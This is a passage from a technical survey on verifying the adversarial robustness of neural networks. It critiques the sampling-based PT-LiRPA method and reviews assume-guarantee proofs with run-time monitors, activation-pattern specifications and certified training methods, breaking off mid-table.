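Marzari and colleagues accept that covering only part of the ball gives a weaker guarantee than related methods do, and they look for a bound on the error between a sampled minimum and the true one. They first try using the Lipschitz constant, L. If a pre-activation changes by at most L per unit of distance, a sample within Δ/L of the minimizing input keeps the error to at most Δ.

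As they acknowledge, this becomes too loose in high dimensions, where random samples almost never land near any given point. The MNIST ball has corners up to 56ε apart, and the points within 2ε of the worst input make up at most 10⁻⁶⁵³ of its volume.

Their final version uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample. Sort a neuron's sampled pre-activations as Y₁ ≤ Y₂ ≤ … ≤ Yₙ. The corrected lower limit is

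Y₁ − (Y₂ − Y₁) / ((1 − p)^(−a) − 1),

and the upper limit is its mirror image. If the two smallest samples are far apart, the true minimum may be well below both, so the correction grows with the distance between them. The exponent a describes how quickly the samples thin out towards the minimum, and the method estimates it from Y₂, Y₃ and a value further in. The number p is the permitted chance of error for one limit. With m neurons and two limits each, all the ranges are right with probability at least 1 − 2mp, and the output bound then holds at every point in the ball.

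This relies on an assumption about the tail of the distribution. *Estimation of the extreme value and the extreme points* gives conditions under which the rescaled distance from the sample minimum to the true minimum approaches the distribution 1 − exp(−cy^α) as the sample grows. The case of uniform samples and a unique minimum point goes back to a 1981 paper by L. de Haan, which Marzari and colleagues build on.

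They state that the assumption holds for smooth activation functions, and that a ReLU network satisfies it once the verifier has split every unstable neuron into its two states. But splitting them all requires the exponential search that the method is meant to avoid. They also report that splits typically discard less than 5% of samples on average. This can't be an average over both branches of a split, because each branch discards the samples that the other keeps, which would make the average 50%.

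The exponent in the correction also seems to be wrong. Suppose the chance of a value within y of the minimum is proportional to y^α, as in the limit law. Given Y₂, the ratio of Y₁'s distance from the minimum to Y₂'s distance, raised to the power α, is then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A correction that is large enough with probability 1 − p therefore has the same formula, but with (1 − p)^(−1/α) in place of (1 − p)^(−a). Since a estimates α, the two agree only when α = 1. For α = 10 and p = 0.01, the published correction is large enough with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, instead of 99%.

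### Which error rate the experiments used

In their first experiment, Marzari and colleagues set p to 0.01 and describe the result as at least 99% confidence. That would be correct for a single limit. For a whole network, the guaranteed confidence is 1 − 2mp, which is zero with 50 neurons and about −40 with 2,048, so the guarantee is empty for any network with 50 or more neurons.

A confidence of 99% for 2,048 neurons requires p to be at most 0.0000024. When p is small, the correction is about (Y₂ − Y₁)/(ap). Lowering p from 0.01 to 0.0000024 therefore raises the correction from roughly 100/a to around 410,000/a times the distance between the two smallest samples, a factor of about 4,100 if everything else is equal. With the exponent 1/α, the correction would be even larger when α is above 1.

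On six MNIST networks with p = 0.01, Marzari and colleagues found that the correction averaged 10.24% of the smallest observed pre-activation with 10,000 samples and 8.32% with 350,000. They call the correction the estimation error, but the experiment doesn't compare it with any true minimum. On the two-layer ReLU network, the average correction was 8.78%. A 4,100-fold increase would bring it to about 360 times the smallest observed value, making the ranges too wide for any verifier to use.

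For the later experiments, they state that 1 − 2mp was at least 0.99, which is hard to reconcile with another of their results. As they raised the confidence per limit on the two-layer ReLU network, the method's bounds became looser than those of α-CROWN above 99.5%. To keep 1 − 2mp at 0.99 or higher, a network of this size needs an error rate per limit about 2,000 times smaller than at that point. Yet they also report certified radii 60% larger than α-CROWN's on the same network, supposedly at the stricter setting. The most likely explanation is that p was about 0.01 throughout.

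Branch and bound makes an error more likely, because each smaller case has newly sampled ranges and the final certificate needs all of them to be right. For a proof with K cases, the guaranteed confidence is 1 − 2mpK, but Marzari and colleagues give 1 − 2mp for the whole search. If each case has 99% confidence, the guaranteed confidence falls to zero at 100 cases.

### How the number of inputs affects sampling

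We can calculate how wrong a sampled range usually is for a first-layer neuron, because IBP gives its true range exactly. For a CIFAR-10 image, the earlier neuron that adds its inputs with equal weights has 3,072 inputs. Their sum can change by up to 3,072ε in either direction, but the largest change among 350,000 uniform samples is typically about 150ε. The samples therefore span only about 5% of the true range.

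The signs of the weights do not affect this figure, and weights drawn from a normal distribution raise it only to about 6%. The number of inputs matters much more. The table gives the same calculation for the input sizes in the paper's experiments.

| Inputs | Where this size occurs | Share of the true range spanned by 350,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | tllVerifyBench | 99.8% |
| 5 | Aircraft collision avoidance | 92% |
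| 16 | CIFAR-10 with lighting changes | 63% |
| 784 | MNIST | 10% |
| 3,072 | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| 9,408 | TinyImageNet | 3% |

Early convolutional layers are easier to sample. A neuron with a 3 × 3 filter over three colour channels depends on only 27 inputs, so the samples span about half of its range. Neurons in later layers are harder to sample because they depend on larger parts of the image.

Taking more samples hardly helps, because going from 350,000 to 700,000 would typically add 5ε to the largest sampled sum, or 0.15% of the maximum possible sum. Such a slow increase is easy to mistake for convergence. Marzari and colleagues chose 350,000 samples because, on the network with 16 inputs, the mean difference between the ranges from smaller samples and those from 350,000 had fallen below 0.001. In the example with 3,072 inputs, the ranges from 330,000 and 350,000 samples would also be nearly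 identical, but both would miss 95% of the true range.

The extreme-value correction doesn't solve this. With typical distances between the largest samples, the estimate of a is about 3, and the correction at p = 0.01 is around 200ε. The corrected range covers roughly 12% of the true one. With p small enough for 2,048 neurons, the corrected range would be hundreds of times too wide, while IBP gives the right range in this case with almost no computation.

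The estimate of a is poor because the samples fall far outside the region that the limit law describes. For this neuron, α is 3,072. The power law is exact only within 2ε of the minimum, and a random sample lands there with probability 1 in 3,072 factorial, a number with more than 9,000 digits. The theorem may well be correct in the limit, but 350,000 samples are too few for it to apply.

A constructed example shows how this could lead to a false certificate. Let z be the sum of the 3,072 pixel changes minus 1,000ε, and let the margin be 1 − ReLU(z)/(1,000ε). In the samples, z never rises above about −850ε, so the neuron looks inactive, and it usually still does after the correction at p = 0.01. PT-LiRPA then computes a margin of 1 and declares the image robust, which a sound verifier would not do, because raising every pixel by ε makes z equal to 2,072ε and the margin about −1.07. PGD also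 misses this adversarial example because the gradient through an inactive ReLU is zero.

### Radii on seven networks

Marzari and colleagues compared the radii from different methods on ten random images for each of seven networks. All methods except CROWN give probabilistic results, with a stated confidence of at least 99%.

| Network | CROWN | PROVEN | Randomized smoothing | PT-LiRPA | PT-LiRPA / CROWN |
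|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 2×[1024], ReLU | 0.0357 | 0.0556 | 0.0461 | 0.0558 | 1.56 |
| MNIST 3×[1024], ReLU | 0.0311 | 0.0352 | 0.0345 | 0.0665 | 2.14 |
| MNIST 2×[1024], tanh | 0.0183 | 0.0292 | 0.0230 | 0.0295 | 1.61 |
| MNIST 3×[1024], tanh | 0.0124 | 0.0136 | 0.0129 | 0.0257 | 2.07 |
| MNIST 4×[1024], sigmoid | 0.0198 | 0.0217 | 0.0244 | 0.0551 | 2.79 |
| CIFAR 5×[2048], ReLU | 0.00241 | 0.00264 | 0.00778 | 0.00874 | 3.62 |
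| CIFAR 7×[1024], ReLU | 0.00198 | 0.00209 | 0.00626 | 0.00471 | 2.37 |

PROVEN, from 2019, combines CROWN-style linear bounds with inequalities about random perturbations. Marzari and colleagues took its results from the original publication because they could not obtain the code. PT-LiRPA performs about as well as PROVEN on the two-layer networks and much better on the deeper ones.

On the last network, randomized smoothing gives a radius about a third larger than PT-LiRPA's, but for a different classifier, which adds random noise to the input many times and returns the most common label. Randomized smoothing uses samples only to estimate how often each label occurs under the noise. This is an average, so the number of samples needed doesn't grow with the number of pixels. PT-LiRPA has to estimate extremes, which get harder to find as the number of pixels grows. Randomized smoothing normally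 certifies a Euclidean radius, and Marzari and colleagues don't explain how they made it comparable with the others.

The improvement over sound verifiers is smaller when the verifier is newer. Marzari and colleagues note that sampling adds less as the proved ranges become tighter. On three of the MNIST networks, they added sampled ranges to α-CROWN, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, a further extension that uses cuts. The radii grew by factors of 1.40 to 1.86 with α-CROWN and 1.42 to 1.58 with GCP-CROWN.

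A larger radius is an improvement only if the image is robust that far. The comparison includes no attacks, so we can't tell from it whether any of the radii are too large. In the earlier table, the average attack distances for networks of the same layout were 0.0856 with two ReLU layers and 0.1037 with three. PT-LiRPA's average radii are lower than both, which is reassuring, but the images were different and individual radii could still be too large.

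The paper reports that sampling takes 0.001 to 0.004 seconds per set of ranges, which can't be right. On the CIFAR network with layers of 2,048 neurons, running 350,000 samples through the first layer alone takes about 2.2 trillion multiplications. The graphics card used, an Nvidia RTX A6000, can't do that many in 0.004 seconds. Perhaps the timer stopped before the card had finished. The total running time on this network rose from 26 to 82 seconds. Marzari and colleagues attribute the increase to the larger radii, but some of it may be due to sampling.

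### A comparison with exact ranges

Marzari and colleagues also used a mixed-integer solver to compute the exact range of all ten class scores for one image on the two-layer ReLU network. PT-LiRPA's ranges contained the exact ones in every case and were narrower than α-CROWN's.

| Method | Mean width of the ten output ranges |
|---|---|
| Exact | 2.28 |
| α-CROWN with sampled ranges | 2.66 |
| α-CROWN | 3.18 |

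Sampling removed about 58% of α-CROWN's excess width here without causing a visible error. This is stronger evidence for the method than the radii, because the exact ranges are known. Marzari and colleagues also checked this network's output ranges against the exact ones in the experiment with rising confidence levels, and report that the method's ranges stayed valid and tighter than α-CROWN's up to 99.5% per limit. But both experiments use the same shallow network and test only its outputs, and an output bound can be valid even when the ranges behind it are too narrow, as in the worked example. Comparing the hidden neurons' ranges with their exact values would have been more informative, and for the first layer IBP provides these values without a solver.

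### Four competition benchmarks

Marzari and colleagues then added PT-LiRPA to α,β-CROWN and ran it on four VNN-COMP benchmarks. "Unsettled" in the table means the verifier found neither a certificate nor a counterexample within the time limit.

| Benchmark | Queries | Declared safe: α,β-CROWN | Declared safe: with PT-LiRPA | Unsettled | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, one property | 45 | 42 | 42 | 0 → 0 | 26 → 16 s |
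| tllVerifyBench | 32 | 15 | 15 | 0 → 0 | 90 → 92 s |
| CIFAR-10 with lighting changes | 72 | 69 | 71 | 2 → 0 | 1,554 → 409 s |
| TinyImageNet | 24 | 15 | 21 | 6 → 0 | 1,430 → 426 s |

The networks in the first two benchmarks have five and two inputs, respectively. Sampling should be fairly accurate with so few inputs, and its answers agree with those of the sound verifier, which had already settled every query. Sampling gains two queries on the third benchmark, where the networks have 16 inputs. Most of the gain comes from TinyImageNet, where the images have 9,408 input values and random sampling is least reliable.

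The time saved on TinyImageNet comes from avoiding timeouts. With a limit of 200 seconds per query, the six unsettled queries account for about 1,200 of α,β-CROWN's 1,430 seconds. The other 18 took it roughly 230 seconds, or about 13 seconds each, compared with an average of 18 seconds for the version with sampling.

The fall in unsettled queries from six to zero could mean that PT-LiRPA correctly settles more queries, or that it accepts too much. On all four benchmarks, it declared every query without a known counterexample safe. A program that ran an attack and declared everything else safe would have produced exactly the same counts. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require testing whether PT-LiRPA refuses to certify unsafe queries on which standard attacks fail.

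### Whether this closes the gap

Unlike certified accuracy, the share of inputs that PT-LiRPA declares safe can exceed true robust accuracy. On TinyImageNet, α,β-CROWN certified 62.5% of the queries, and no counterexample was found for 87.5%, which left a gap of 25 percentage points. PT-LiRPA declared 87.5% safe. Marzari and colleagues report this as an increase in "verified accuracy", but none of the additional queries was proved safe, so the gap is still 25 points.

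Nobody can tell from the published counts how many of the six additional queries are safe. If a sound verifier with more time proved all six, PT-LiRPA's percentage would be correct. If one of them had an adversarial example, the true figure would lie between the two percentages, and PT-LiRPA's would be too high.

Marzari and colleagues don't present the method as a replacement for proofs. They argue that it adds information about queries on which formal verification runs out of time or gives bounds too loose to use. They also object that a formal verifier rejects a whole region because of a single adversarial input, such as a change to one pixel, and makes no distinction between a rare failure and a large unsafe area. In their view, a very small loss of certainty is a reasonable price for an answer in such cases. (They put the loss at 0.01% in their discussion of the benchmarks, although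 a confidence of 99% allows for 1%.)

The point about rare failures is reasonable when nobody is choosing the input, but random testing already measures how rare they are. For adversarial robustness, the argument depends on the 99% figure, and the calculations above give little reason to trust that figure on image classifiers. It describes how often the method would be right over repeated draws of samples, but for the neuron with 3,072 equal weights, the raw sampled range would be wrong in practically every draw.

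Even without that figure, PT-LiRPA could help choose which queries to give a long run of a complete verifier. A query it declares safe may be a better candidate than one where even the sampled ranges are inconclusive. The eight queries it newly declared safe on the two image benchmarks would be a good place to test this.

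## Using recorded activations as assumptions in a proof

PT-LiRPA treats sampled ranges as if they held for the whole ball. A verifier can instead make the recorded ranges a condition of the proof. The proof is then sound, but it covers only inputs whose hidden activations lie inside those ranges. A separate program, called a run-time monitor, checks whether each new input meets this condition.

### Recorded ranges in a driving network

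*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2019) applied this idea to an Audi network that computes where a car should go next from camera images. One goal was to prove that the suggested steering is never to the far left when the road bends to the right. But nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as a constraint on pixels, and such networks can have millions of neurons, too many for an exact verifier.

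A small extra network, the characterizer, expresses the condition. It is trained to detect whether the road bends to the right, using the activations at a layer near the output. The verifier then leaves out everything before that layer and searches for activation values that make the characterizer output "yes" and the remaining layers output "far left".

This search needs a starting region, which Cheng and colleagues obtained by running training images from a stretch of the German A9 motorway through the network and recording each neuron's smallest and largest value at the chosen layer. Bounds computed from all possible pixel values would be sound, but they report that such bounds always led to counterexamples unlike anything a camera would record, such as images without texture.

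Separate ranges for each neuron were often too loose. Suppose two adjacent neurons take the values (0, 0.1), (0.3, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.6) on three images. Their ranges also allow (0.5, 0.1), although the second value was always 0.1 above the first. In some cases the team therefore also recorded the smallest and largest difference between adjacent neurons, which excludes such points.

The full argument, known as assume-guarantee reasoning, has three parts:

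1. Assume that every input's activations at the chosen layer lie in the recorded region.
2. Prove that no point in this region makes the characterizer answer yes and also leads to the forbidden output.
3. Check the assumption for each input while the car is driving.

In this way Cheng and colleagues proved the property about steering to the far left. They could not prove that the network never suggests steering straight on when the road bends to the right, and they suspect the network itself is the main reason.

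The monitor does not check the characterizer, which can also be wrong. If γ is the probability that the road bends to the right and the characterizer answers no, the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ. Because γ is measured over all images, it can be much smaller than the share of right bends that the proof leaves out. For example, if a fifth of the images show such bends and the characterizer misses 5% of them, γ is only 1%.

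### When the monitor fires

If an activation leaves the recorded region, the proof doesn't apply to that input, although the output may still be correct. The monitor raises a warning, which may mean that the training data were incomplete or that the car is in conditions it wasn't designed for. The rest of the system then has to handle the warning.

A robot can often fall back on a safe action. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025), a monitor computes which states the system could soon reach and can trigger a fail-safe before the system leaves the certified region. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes a controller that acts freely inside a region certified in advance, while a shield replaces any unsafe action outside it. An image classifier usually has no such fallback and can only withhold a prediction.

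The monitor also has to check the same region the proof covers. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a monitor that raises an alarm only when the number of neurons outside their bounds exceeds a threshold. This should reduce false alarms, but a proof that assumes every neuron is within its bounds doesn't cover inputs that the monitor accepts with some neurons outside theirs.

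Retraining changes the activations, so the proof has to be checked again. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) reuses stored bounds for the layers and checks whether the retrained network stays within them. For four fine-tuned versions of a network that steers a model car, the check took less than a tenth of the original computation.

### One activation pattern per class

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) record whether each neuron is on or off instead of its range. For each class, they run the training images through the network and count how often each neuron is on. Given a threshold δ, the class's pattern fixes a neuron as on if it is on for at least a share δ of the images, and as off if it is on for at most 1 − δ. It leaves all other neurons free.

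Here is a made-up example with five neurons, 100 images of one class and δ = 0.95.

| Neuron | Images where it is on | State in the pattern | Images that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | on | none |
| 2 | 97 | on | 12, 40, 77 |
| 3 | 60 | free | not applicable |
| 4 | 4 | off | 5, 40, 63, 81 |
| 5 | 1 | off | 63 |

The pattern is (on, on, free, off, off). Images 5, 12, 40, 63, 77 and 81 fall outside it, so it covers 94 of the 100 images. Each fixed neuron matches the pattern on at least 95 images, but the whole pattern covers fewer because different neurons exclude different images. With hundreds of neurons, coverage can fall much further. Raising δ to 1 would fix only neuron 1 and cover all 100 images, but the region would be larger and the property would be harder to prove.

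### How fixed signs tighten later layers

Geng and colleagues use the verifier Marabou. They replace a neuron's ReLU with the constraints a = z and z ≥ 0 if the pattern fixes the neuron as on, or a = 0 and z ≤ 0 if the pattern fixes it as off. The verifier can then treat the neuron as stable, so the neuron adds no error to later layers.

In the earlier network with four hidden neurons, p₁ has the interval [−36, 28], and CROWN proves only that the output y is at least −42. If the pattern fixes p₁ as off, its state at the centre of the ball, then r₁ = 0 and y = r₂, so y is at least 0. This bound is exact, since y = 0 at (0, −1). Fixing a neuron can also make later neurons stable. If the pattern fixed z₁ as off instead, p₁ would equal −2a₂ and could never be positive.

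The true minimum of y over the whole ball is −33, so only 9 of the 42 units gained by fixing p₁ come from removing looseness. The other 33 come from excluding inputs where p₁ is on, including (2, 1.5), where y reaches −33. Branch and bound would also have to prove the property for the excluded inputs.

### Coverage on MNIST

A lower threshold fixes more neurons, so the proof is easier but covers fewer images. The table adds up the counts that Geng and colleagues give for each digit in the 10,000-image MNIST test set.

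| Threshold δ | Images that follow their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 97.5% | 208 |
| 0.99 | 78.2% | 24 |
| 0.95 | 29.2% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 7.8% | 0 |

At δ = 0.99, they proved that every possible input that follows the pattern for digit 1 gets the label 1. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of that digit, or 84%. These images make up 9.6% of the whole test set, although the abstract describes them as 84% of the data on MNIST.

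The proof doesn't extend to every digit. On a network with four layers of 256 neurons, the verifier found an input that follows the pattern for 9 at δ = 0.99 but that the network labels as 4.

### Larger balls on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Geng and colleagues also combine patterns with ordinary perturbation balls, so that the proof covers only inputs that are in the ball and follow the pattern. They tested this on seven MNIST queries from VNN-COMP that had known adversarial examples. With δ = 0.99, they proved all seven at ε = 0.05, the largest perturbation in the competition's MNIST queries, and six of the seven at ε = 0.3. They describe this increase in ε as an order of magnitude, but it is a factor of six.

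For CIFAR-10, they used a convolutional network with 2,568 ReLUs and seven more queries with known adversarial examples. The table gives the number proved.

| ε | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.024 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.12 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The largest ε is ten times the smallest, but there are reasons to be cautious about it. Each proof rules out only one wrong label instead of nine. The paper doesn't report coverage for the CIFAR-10 patterns, and on MNIST a threshold of 0.90 leaves less than 8% of the images. A proof would also succeed trivially if no input in the ball followed the pattern, and the published results don't show whether the image at the center of each ball follows its pattern.

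### Smaller patterns

How often a neuron is on doesn't determine whether the proof needs it fixed. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, start with the full pattern and free one neuron at a time, fixing it again only if the proof fails or takes more than five minutes. The table shows the results for three digits on the four-layer MNIST network, starting from δ = 0.99.

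| Digit | Fixed neurons | Test images covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751 → 480 | 71.5% → 98.8% |
| 1 | 745 → 491 | 70.1% → 98.6% |
| 4 | 712 → 506 | 75.2% → 97.5% |

This takes more than 700 verifier calls per digit. Freeing random groups of neurons takes about 30 and still covers 93% to 94% of the images.

The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the earlier paper reported a starting coverage of 84% for digit 1, apparently with the same threshold. The later paper also accepts proofs that hold only within a perturbation ball, and its table doesn't show which kind of proof each pattern has. A proof that holds only within a ball doesn't cover test images outside it, even if they follow the pattern.

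For these three digits, the estimated volume of the region grew by a factor of a million to a billion. But with 784 pixels, a billionfold increase in volume corresponds to widening each pixel's range by only about 2.7%.

*Prophecy*, a tool by Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), uses decision trees to find conditions on a layer's activations that predict a label. In their MNIST example, an on-off rule for the digit 2 covers 18% of the relevant test images. A rule for the digit 5 covers 78%, but it uses a ten-neuron layer that appears to hold the class scores, so the rule is close to restating the prediction.

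Prophecy also uses Marabou to prove its rules. If the first attempt fails, it restricts the layer's activations to the values from a single image, and then the input to that image. The last proof always succeeds because it covers only one point, so the size of the final region matters as much as whether a proof exists.

### What happens under attack

An attacker can choose a perturbation that takes the input outside the region. For one training image of a 1, Geng and colleagues used a verifier to find adversarial examples that the network labels 0, 2 and 8 at ε = 0.2. These inputs still fool the network after the proof succeeds, because the proof shows only that none of them follows the pattern for 1.

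A monitor may not catch them either, because it has no access to the true label and can only check whether an input follows the pattern for the label the network assigned. If an attack changes a 1 into an input that follows the pattern for 8, the network returns 8 and the monitor accepts the input. Geng and colleagues prove that at δ = 0.99 no input can follow two digits' patterns at once, but this doesn't rule out an attack that moves an image from one pattern to another.

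The 2024 paper reports a test on VGG-19, a large image classifier that current verifiers can't handle for this purpose. The patterns rejected every adversarial example from two standard attacks, but on average they covered only about 40% of the training images in their classes, so they would also reject most ordinary images. The paper doesn't describe attacks designed to stay inside a pattern, which would be a harder test.

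To produce a certificate comparable to those in earlier sections, a verifier has to prove that every point in the ball gets the correct label. It could do this by showing that the whole ball lies inside the region for the correct class, meaning every fixed neuron keeps its sign throughout the ball. But those neurons would then already be stable, so the pattern would not tighten their relaxations. The pattern could still save time, because the rest of the proof has to be done only once per class.

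In the 100-image example, suppose a verifier proves that the whole ball stays inside the correct pattern for 40 of the 94 covered images. For another 35, it proves only that no point in the ball follows another class's pattern. Certified accuracy is then 40%. The monitor prevents a wrong answer on 75 images, but an attacker may be able to force it to reject 35 of them. It also rejects the 6 uncovered images without any attack. Reporting only the 94% coverage would leave out the certified accuracy and the rejections an attacker may be able to force.

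The fourteen MNIST and CIFAR-10 queries also do not narrow the gap between certified and empirical robustness, because adversarial examples were already known for all of them at the original perturbation sizes.

Activation patterns can also speed up verification without weakening the certificate. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) groups images with similar patterns and verifies the balls around them together. The patterns only determine which images share a query, and the proof still covers every point in each ball.

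## How training changes neuron stability and the size of the gap

*Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of training the same convolutional MNIST network. At ε = 0.2, all four versions classified about 96% of images correctly under PGD attack. α,β-CROWN certified at most 2.3% of images for three of them and 46.3% for the fourth.

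All four versions used the same architecture and verifier, so the difference comes from the weights. Training determines how many neurons are unstable at a given ε and how quickly the intervals widen from layer to layer. In the three versions that were hard to certify, 83% to 96% of neurons were unstable, compared with 31% in the fourth.

### The ReLU stability loss

An early way to train for stable neurons comes from *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2019). During training, the method computes bounds l and u for each hidden neuron and adds this term to the usual loss:

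−tanh(1 + lu)

The product lu is negative when the neuron is unstable and positive when both bounds have the same sign. With bounds −0.5 and 2, the loss term is 0. Raising the lower bound to −0.1 reduces it to −0.66, and for a stable neuron with bounds 1 and 3 it is almost −1. Minimising the loss therefore pushes the two bounds to the same side of zero, which directly reduces the share of unstable neurons.

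The formula has two weaknesses. For a neuron with bounds −36 and 28, the term is almost exactly 1 and barely changes when the weights change slightly, so training gets almost no signal from the neurons with the widest bounds. The term also changes when layers are rescaled as described earlier, even though the network's function stays the same. If rescaling makes both bounds a thousand times smaller, the term falls to −0.76, although the neuron is still unstable.

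### Training for consistent neuron behaviour

Liu and colleagues use observed activations instead of bounds. They call a neuron consistent between an image x and a nearby image x′ if its pre-activation has the same sign for both. Their loss rewards consistency at the worst x′ that an attack can find:

1. Start at a random point in the ball and take gradient steps that make the activations less consistent with those at x.
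2. For each hidden layer, compute the cosine similarity between the pre-activations at x and at x′. Smaller layers get more weight.
3. Subtract a penalty for any difference between the two outputs.
4. Multiply the result by a constant β and subtract it from the usual classification loss.

The cosine similarity replaces a count of matching signs, which has no useful gradient. It is only a rough substitute. For example, the pre-activations (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1) have a similarity of 0.9998, although the second neuron is active in the first and inactive in the second.

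Because the method compares only two inputs at a time, it can't guarantee that a neuron is stable. This doesn't affect soundness, since the verifier computes proper bounds after training. The table shows the results for a smaller MNIST network at ε = 0.3. Adversarial training trains the network on images altered by PGD, and TRADES is a variant that also penalises differences between the outputs for clean and altered images.

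| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy | Unstable neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 98.3% | 80.0% | 8.2% | 62.8% |
| TRADES | 99.1% | 92.8% | 13.3% | 97.1% |
| ReLU stability loss | 99.2% | 91.8% | 3.9% | 98.6% |
| Neuron consistency | 98.9% | 91.4% | 47.4% | 46.1% |

The certified figures come from 1,000 test images, with a time limit of 120 seconds per image. If the PGD figures cover the full test set, the gaps between the two columns are approximate.

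The ReLU stability loss leaves the most unstable neurons, even though it is the only method here that penalises them directly. It also had the largest share of unstable neurons, or tied for the largest, on all three MNIST architectures at every ε tested. A likely reason is that the bounds are very wide at ε = 0.3, where the loss gives almost no signal. Adding consistency training to the loss reduced the unstable share from 98.6% to 33.7% and raised certified accuracy from 3.9% to 79.0%.

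Networks with similar shares of unstable neurons can have very different certified accuracy. On the largest MNIST network at ε = 0.3, consistency training alone made 52.5% of the neurons stable, but the verifier certified no images. Adding the ReLU stability loss raised the stable share only to 53.8% while raising certified accuracy to 38.9%. Certified accuracy evidently also depends on how loose the remaining relaxations are and how much they affect the output.

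### Training on interval bounds

Certified training computes the loss from the verifier's bounds. With one rival class and margin m, the usual classification loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Suppose the smallest margin in the ball is 2, an attack finds a point with margin 2.5, and IBP proves only that the margin is at least −1. Adversarial training uses 2.5 and gets a loss of 0.08, while IBP training uses −1 and gets 1.31. IBP training can reduce this loss by raising the margin or by narrowing the intervals.

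Gowal and colleagues began training with ε, the perturbation size, at 0 and increased it gradually, because the intervals at the full perturbation size would initially have been too wide for training to work.

Surprisingly, training methods that use IBP have usually done better than those that use tighter relaxations. To explain this, Mao and colleagues cite *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović and colleagues, 2022), which found that tighter relaxations lead to harder optimisation problems. For example, under CROWN's rule for the lower slope, a tiny change in the weights can switch a neuron's slope from 0 to 1. In the earlier example network, those two slopes gave output bounds of −42 and −66. Gradient descent has trouble with such jumps, which IBP avoids because its bounds change continuously with the weights.

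IBP training also changes the network in a way that makes IBP bounds tighter. Comparing bounds on an ordinarily trained network therefore doesn't predict how well each will work in training.

### Propagation tightness

Mao and colleagues measure this change with propagation tightness, the ratio of the width of an output's true range to the width of its IBP interval. A value of 1 means that IBP is exact. In the earlier example network, the IBP interval was 1.70 times as wide as the true range, so the propagation tightness was 0.59.

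For a two-layer linear network with d hidden neurons and random normal weights, the expected tightness is close to √(π/2d). This is because a sum of d products with random signs grows like √d, while the sum of their absolute values, which IBP uses, grows like d. With 500 hidden neurons the tightness is 0.056, so the IBP interval is about 18 times too wide. Making the layer four times wider halves the tightness. Depth has a much stronger effect, because every two layers multiply the tightness by another such factor. With six layers of this width, the tightness is at most 0.00018.

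In a ReLU network, tightness varies from input to input. Mao and colleagues calculate it for a ball around the input small enough that no neuron changes state. On a small MNIST network trained at ε = 0.05, this value differed from the exact tightness by less than 0.5% at radii up to 0.05 and by 2.2% at 0.1.

IBP training raises tightness, and the effect is stronger with a larger training radius. On a small CIFAR-10 network, IBP training raised tightness to 0.98, while adversarial training hardly changed it. The table shows results for a four-layer CIFAR-10 network. IBP-R adds a small IBP-based penalty to adversarial training. SABR runs IBP only on a small box around an adversarial example, so its loss can miss worse points elsewhere in the ball, though a complete verifier still checks the whole ball after training.

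| Method | ε | Tightness | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| Adversarial training | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not reported |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
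| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

Tighter networks have lower clean accuracy at both radii, because the condition on path signs that makes IBP exact severely restricts what a network can compute. At 2/255 this restriction outweighs the benefit of tighter bounds, and IBP has the lowest certified accuracy of the three methods with a certified figure. At 8/255 the two tightest networks have the highest certified accuracy. For SABR, tightness depends mainly on the size of the small box and hardly on ε, so a practitioner can choose how much of this restriction to accept.

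A network's depth and width also affect its certified accuracy after training. With IBP training at 2/255, certified accuracy on the training images rose up to seven layers and then fell. Tightness was lowest at seven layers and rose in deeper networks, which suggests that the extra layers forced training to restrict the weights more. Widening the network gave smaller but steady gains. On test images, doubling the width raised SABR's certified accuracy at 2/255 from 62.84% to 63.28%. Mao and colleagues state that extra width helped in every setting, but their results include a small fall for IBP at 8/255, from 34.17% to 33.98%.

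### Learning from empirically robust teachers

Adversarially trained networks have better clean and empirical accuracy than certified ones, but verifiers can prove little about them. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) uses such a network as a teacher for a certified student with the same architecture. Its method, CC-Dist, builds on CC-IBP, which computes its loss on a weighted average of the margins under attack and the margins that IBP can prove. CC-Dist adds a penalty when the student's activations before the last layer differ from the teacher's, and applies it to a similar average of the activations under attack and their IBP bounds.

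Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, do not use the teacher in the interval bounds. Their method, AD-CERT, trains the student to give the same class probabilities on an attacked image as the teacher gives on the clean one, and adds an ordinary IBP loss. They also reran CC-Dist in their own setup. Empirical accuracy in the table is measured under AutoAttack.

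| Dataset and ε | Method | Results from | Clean | Empirical | Certified | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-IBP | De Palma | 79.83% | 69.03% | 63.51% | 5.52 |
| | CC-Dist | De Palma | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% | 6.19 |
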